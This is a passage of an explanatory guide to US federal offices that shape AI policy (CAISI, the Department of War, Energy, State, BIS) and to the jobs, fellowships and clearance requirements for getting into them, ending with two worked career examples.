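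In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two directors. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes the plan to The Information, which cited a White House official who complained about poor coordination with Commerce. The move might give the testers more influence over decisions, but it would also make it harder for them to publish a result that embarrassed the president.

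### War

The Department of War matters mainly because it is such a large customer. It can refuse to buy an AI system, demand changes to it or pay for one that no private buyer wants. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security AI, directs the department to reform procurement so that it can adopt frontier models faster. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements. These would bind only companies that sell to the department.

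The Chief Digital and AI Office leads AI adoption across the Department of War. It was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its staff support the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that commanders use to combine intelligence and follow a battle. The office said existing programmes and partnerships would continue.

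However, it has become harder to find out who works there. Its new website names only the head, Cameron Stanley, and the deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who ran Maven, and an anonymous source said several senior posts were empty (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Applicants may want to find out who would manage them before accepting a job.

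The office of the Under Secretary of War for Policy has coordinated Directive 3000.09, which contains the department's rules on autonomous weapons, since the department first wrote them. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it does not ban them. NSPM-11 requires a new version of the directive and a yearly review. Crowell & Moring thinks the update could radically change American policy. Because the directive is an internal rule, the secretary can rewrite it without Congress, and a few people in the policy office can have a lot of influence over the wording.

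Research money goes through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. His organisation includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research. Horizon thinks these offices may work on NSPM-11's projects to test AI systems and make them more robust and controllable. DARPA and the National Science Foundation already have an initiative in this area, AI Forge. Michael's organisation is probably a better place to look for a researcher worried about unreliable AI than the Super Intelligence Office, whose main job is to deploy AI quickly.

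Military budgets can also grow very fast. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" project in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The requested increase of $133 million is more than half of BIS's 2026 budget.

NSPM-11 also has War help with the plan for computing power and with exchanges through which national security agencies can share data and models.

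### Energy

The Energy Department has little power to regulate AI, but it has 17 national laboratories. Outside organisations run most of them under contract, and the laboratories also do work for other agencies. Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they have classified facilities and experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

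At headquarters, the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps coordinates AI work across the department and the laboratories. The office is small compared with the work it coordinates. The Biden administration's 2025 budget asked for $5 million for the office that then coordinated the department's AI work and $1.15 billion for the department's advanced computing research programme, according to the Future of Life Institute. A policy specialist would fit best at headquarters, while a scientist would usually find more to do at a laboratory.

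The Energy Department's main AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research by combining AI with the laboratories' computers and data. Other agencies have since joined, including NIST, which takes part through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST 2026). NSPM-11 gives Energy national security work, which is to run through Genesis. Energy must also help build the data and model exchanges and support the computing plan, which includes new high-security computing facilities and a "test range" for national security AI.

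If CAISI loses its role, some model testing could move to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have a large scientific workforce, experience evaluating models and secure facilities. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, suggested in mid-2025 that Energy, War or the intelligence agencies could evaluate whether AI helps people make weapons of mass destruction. The case for moving tests is strongest for biological and nuclear weapons, where a tester may need to know secret information to recognise a dangerous answer.

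The Energy Department is weaker for general testing, because a weapons laboratory would find it harder than CAISSI to discuss results with outside researchers. When the administration wanted more control over CAISSI in October, it planned to move the centre's senior officials to the White House rather than to Energy.

### State

State can persuade allies but can't give orders to AI companies. Its strongest formal power over AI is probably its right to review export licences. Otherwise, its staff negotiate with other governments, attend summits and take part in international standards bodies.

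Two under secretaries share most of the State Department's AI work. The Under Secretary for Economic Affairs ("E") handles economic and technology diplomacy and oversees the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. "E" also runs Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. The Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security ("T") covers weapons, nonproliferation and the security side of new technologies. The new Bureau of Emerging Threats is part of "T". "E" is the better fit for somebody interested in chip supply, and "T" for somebody interested in military AI or a possible treaty.

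Pax Silica depends on other countries' goodwill, which State doesn't fully control. Singapore took part in the coalition's first summit in December 2025. Eleven months later, Commerce included it among the five countries that need licences for American AI chips. State's diplomats have to explain such decisions to partners even when they would have preferred different ones.

State's one task under NSPM-11 is the strategy on foreign AI threats, which includes sharing intelligence with allies. The department may have more influence than this suggests because Secretary of State Marco Rubio is also national security adviser, but it would lose that advantage when he leaves.

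### How the offices compare

| Office | Legal force | Money | Technical staff | How easily a president can move the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Strong: can forbid exports under a permanent statute | $235 million in fiscal 2026 | Engineers and investigators, but too few | Hard to move, easy to redirect |
| CAISSI | None over companies | Depends on NIST's budget | Small specialist teams | Very easy |
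| War | Strong over its own contracts and weapons | By far the most | Many, across several organisations | Easy for single tasks, hard for purchasing |
| Energy | Little over companies | Over $1 billion a year for advanced computing in the 2025 request | The largest scientific workforce of the four departments | Hard, because of the laboratories' equipment and secure sites |
| State | Reviews export licences | Small for AI | Few | Easy |

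BIS has the most legal power over companies, but its staff are also the most exposed to senior officials changing their minds. Within a year, it approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China and then tightened the rules on data centres elsewhere.

National laboratories such as Livermore cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but they are among the few places where a president can get a classified test of whether that model could help build a weapon. CAISI has similar expertise in some fields but lacks their buildings, supercomputers and basis in statute. A law like the one Obernolte wants would make CAISI harder to abolish, though a president could still leave it without a permanent director or keep its findings secret.

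## How people get into these offices

CAISI is the obvious place for someone who wants to test AI models for the government, but it isn't hiring. Its careers page has a notice saying so for each of the six teams. NIST updated the page on September 30, 2026, and the notices were still there in mid-November. A permanent director or more money from Congress could change this quickly, so the page is worth checking every few weeks.

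An influential office can be a poor target for other reasons too. The NSA has a leading role in testing models, but newcomers often wait a long time for a security clearance. White House offices are close to the president, but few people start their policy careers there. Under President Biden, 41 percent of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, according to 80,000 Hours.

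### Citizenship and clearances

Most federal jobs require US citizenship, including every job at CAISI. Noncitizens have better chances at think tanks, and some congressional offices can hire green card holders.

A security clearance takes from a few months to more than a year, so somebody who already has one can start much sooner. Illegal drug use or worrying foreign ties can make it harder to get. Applicants can't request a clearance themselves, because an agency or contractor has to sponsor them.

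Horizon lists the Energy Department, NIST (including its AI testing centre), OPM and parts of Treasury as places where some of the work is unclassified, though some jobs there may still require a clearance. Applicants may want to ask whether they could begin on unclassified work while the clearance investigation continues.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who pays | Where | Length | Who can apply | Status in December 2026 |
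|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive civil service | The agency | Any agency | Permanent or fixed term | Mostly US citizens | Varies by office |
| Political appointment | The agency or White House office | Senior and advisory posts | At most until the administration ends | Usually people aligned with the president's party | No general application round |
| Horizon Fellowship | Horizon | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | 6 or 12 months, up to two years in all | Technology experts; junior fellows go only to think tanks | Closed August 30 |
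| Horizon AI Rapid Response | Horizon | Executive branch | Temporary, full time | US citizens with relevant experience | Closed July 22 |
| Horizon AI for Science (Genesis Mission) | Horizon and partners run it | National laboratories | About a year | People who have built AI models in industry | Closed July 31 |
| AAAS fellowships | Mostly the host agency, for agency placements | Agencies, Congress, courts | Usually a year, often renewable | Scientists and engineers, usually with doctorates | Usual November 1 deadline has passed |
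| US Tech Force | The agency | Agencies | One to two years | Technologists | Was recruiting in June |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Unclear | Department of War | On call | US citizens with clearances | Not open |

Anyone who starts looking in December 2026 has missed most of the fellowships. The realistic choices for the next few months are ordinary job applications and perhaps the Tech Force.

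### Government jobs

Most civil service jobs appear on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website. Go Government, a guide to federal careers, suggests narrowing a search with the government's four-digit codes for types of work. Data science is 1560 and computer science is 1550, while AI policy jobs often come under 0301, a general administrative category. The codes are of limited help. Go Government's AI page showed 784 openings on December 2, but nearly all of those at the top of the list were ordinary IT jobs, such as running an army network.

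Agency hiring is slow and opaque, and applicants may wait months for a reply. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to an influential post takes so long. It is more positive about the civil service for people with substantial experience outside government.

OPM has authorised agencies to fill technical AI jobs by "direct hire" through 2028, a faster procedure that lets managers skip most of the usual rules for ranking candidates, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute, a think tank close to the administration, thinks pay is the larger obstacle. The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, which the institute compares with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. New officials may also have to sell most of their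 shares in technology companies, which could cost an early employee of an AI company far more than the lower salary.

Career jobs have also become less secure. In January 2025 President Trump revived a category of career jobs, now called Schedule Policy/Career, for staff whose work influences policy. Agencies can dismiss people in these jobs much more easily, and OPM has estimated that the category could cover about 50,000 positions. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told Axios in *Trump's OPM director* (2025) that stability was a "terrible way to attract" federal workers. The America First Policy Institute argues that strong job protections make managers reluctant to hire at all. That may be true, but the protections also matter to staff who test AI models and may have to report that one the administration likes has failed.

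Political appointees can have more influence than civil servants, but they almost always need ties to the president's party. Even past donations to the other party can disqualify a person. An appointee who joins in 2027 can expect to leave by January 2029, when President Trump's term ends.

### Collin Burns and CAISI

Politics can also affect technical jobs. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the testing centre, then called CAISI. While Burns was still going through the paperwork, the department picked Chris Fall instead.

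*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, and that a spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, so his record made him a plausible choice.

The suspected reason is Burns's time at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Given the timing, this seems likely to have mattered, but nobody in the administration has said so publicly. Mitchell reports the dispute as background, and none of her sources gives it as the reason. Press accounts attribute the decision to the White House, while the official statement presents it as Commerce's own.

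Burns was being considered for the top job, and a junior engineer would probably get less scrutiny. Still, it is risky to resign from a company before an agency confirms a start date.

### The Tech Force and the reserve

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into agencies. Large agencies are meant to get teams of 30 to 40, with managers from the private sector. OPM director Scott Kupor told Fortune he wanted more people from the private sector to spend a couple of years in government. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. The June order on AI security required OPM to expand the programme's cybersecurity hiring, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted.

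The Pentagon has its own branch of the programme, "War Force", which *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) reported on June 30. It takes young recruits for two years, and its announcement promised access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). That promise warrants some caution, since the programme's main purpose is to help the military adopt AI.

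The AI National Security Strategic Reserve is further behind. It was due by early October, but NSPM-11 didn't explain how OPM should set it up. On December 1, OPM briefly put a draft recruitment site online at scout.gov. A spokesperson said this was a mistake, according to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which summarises a report by The Washington Sun. Under the draft, members would keep their jobs and advise the Department of War in emergencies. They would probably become "special government employees", who can work up to 130 days a year. Members would need a clearance before joining, so the reserve won't help a newcomer get one.

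### Fellowships

The Horizon Fellowship is the most general of the nonprofit routes. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 group. The base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Applicants need expertise in a technology but no policy experience. Training starts in January, fellows look for a host in April and May, and most begin work in the summer. Horizon says that nearly all fellows find a host and that over 90 percent of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. These figures may overstate the fellowship's effect, since Horizon selects people who would probably do well anyway.

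If the timetable stays the same, the next group will apply in summer 2027 and start in summer 2028. That is a long wait for anyone who expects the important decisions soon.

AI Rapid Response is quicker, but it is for people who can be useful from their first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000, and from $250,000 for senior fellows, so a fellow could earn more than the official who supervises them. Horizon preferred candidates with a security clearance but did not require one.

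The AI for Science Fellowship sends AI specialists to the national laboratories to work on the Genesis Mission. Charles Yang left an AI startup for the Energy Department in 2023. In Horizon's *The “AI for Science” opportunity*, he says laboratory directors complained more about a shortage of AI talent than a shortage of computing power or funding. Genesis is mainly a science programme, so anyone who wants to evaluate dangerous capabilities should check that the project involves that work before accepting.

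The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older programme, the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships. It suits a scientist with a doctorate who would be happy to work on more than AI.

TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices rather than agencies. It can still help someone get into an agency later, because committees write the laws that agencies carry out and question the officials who run them. A fellow with the House Science Committee, for example, might work on a bill to make CAISI permanent and get to know people at NIST and the national laboratories. The fellow would still have to apply for an agency job like anybody else, and having worked for one party in Congress could count against them under a president from the other.

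80,000 Hours still mentions the Presidential Management Fellowship as a way into White House offices, but President Trump ordered an end to the programme in February 2025.

### The dispute over outside-funded fellows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, think tanks and other nonprofits. The home employer usually keeps paying the person's salary, and the agency may reimburse some or all of it. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several agencies about AI specialists who had joined them this way. He argued that they might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders" and that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration from the inside.

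The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one case. Ben Buchanan came to the White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China. The think tank got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders were Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which later urged President Trump to keep the restrictions.

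This evidence is weaker than it appears. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so no donor paid for his time at the White House. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also points out that both Biden and Trump have used the act to hire AI experts. And donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Examiner acknowledges.

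Horizon is a better test of the criticism because it pays its fellows itself. IRS filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no money from companies or governments. That policy prevents AI companies from funding fellows directly, but it still allows donations from people who own shares in those companies. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

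The programmes mainly reply that the host office is in charge. Horizon says hosts fully supervise and direct its fellows' work. AAAS's *Applicant Agreements & Signature* forbids fellows from giving special consideration to anyone who contributes to their pay, and states that their responsibility is to the office where they work.

These rules probably prevent most direct favours, but they can't do much about selection, which seems to be the stronger part of Cruz's complaint. A donor who pays to train and place people with a particular outlook will make that outlook more common in government, even if no fellow does the donor a favour. The programmes are also less separate than they look. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to grant records.

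But agencies that turned away outside-funded fellows would still need experts, and the government's own programmes have similar problems. The Tech Force uses managers from industry, and members of the reserve would stay on their employers' payrolls. Officials said reserve members would not advise on anything connected with their employers, but that will be hard when only a few companies make the most advanced models. Publicly disclosing who pays each fellow and what they work on would help in both cases. Fellows will probably be asked about their funding long after the placement ends.

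### A machine learning engineer who wants to test models

Suppose an engineer is a US citizen with a master's degree, five years of experience building models at a technology company, and no security clearance.

CAISI is the best match for the work, and the Energy Department's national laboratories come next. Both do some unclassified work. The NSA tests models too, but the wait for a clearance makes it a bad first choice.

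Because CAISI is closed to applicants and the Horizon deadlines have passed, the engineer should apply directly to the laboratories in December. The contractors that run most of them do their own hiring, so many of the jobs won't appear on USAJOBS. Livermore is a good place to start because it has both supercomputers and weapons experts. The engineer should ask whether a job involves evaluating models or only using them, and whether the laboratory would sponsor a clearance. The engineer should also check whether the Tech Force is still taking applications and, if so, ask about placements at NIST or Energy.

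The NRC Research Associateship Program, which normally takes researchers with doctorates, is another route into CAISI's Applied Systems team. It has application rounds in February and August.

If this hasn't worked by spring, the engineer could fall back on a short fellowship outside government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a three-month programme in summer 2026 that paid $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows, and allowed remote work, according to Rutgers. Applications closed on February 2, so the engineer should look for the 2027 deadline in January. A job with an independent model evaluator would be even better preparation, because the engineer could publish results that CAISI's staff would recognise when hiring resumes.

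### A China trade analyst who wants to work on chips

Suppose a think tank analyst has studied China's semiconductor imports for six years. The analyst is a US citizen, once lived in Shanghai and has no security clearance.

BIS is the first choice because it writes and enforces the chip rules. State is second, since its staff review export licences and negotiate with the countries that chips pass through. The White House has more say over the direction of chip policy, but it would be hard to get a first government job there.

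The main route is a mid-level civil service job at BIS. The bureau has asked Congress for money to more than double its enforcement positions, and an analyst who can trace shipments through front companies would be useful there. It makes sense to search USAJOBS for the bureau's name rather than "AI", since listings for licensing jobs may not include that term. The analyst could also watch for another round of AI Rapid Response, which welcomed expertise in US-China policy and supply chains in 2026.

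The years in Shanghai are useful experience, but they could slow a security clearance. The analyst should start listing foreign contacts, addresses and trips now, because investigators will ask for them. The analyst may also want to consider whether to accept a job that might involve approving chip sales to China one month and blocking them the next.

Congress is the best fallback. Horizon has placed fellows with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which works on the same issues, although the House must decide in January 2027 whether to continue it. Horizon also has a part-time Career Accelerator for people who need money or contacts while changing careers. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) says the program can support mid-career professionals through a transition of three to twelve months. The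 last deadline was in June, so until the next one the analyst would do best to stay at the think tank and publish research on chip smuggling that BIS's enforcement staff have good reason to read.
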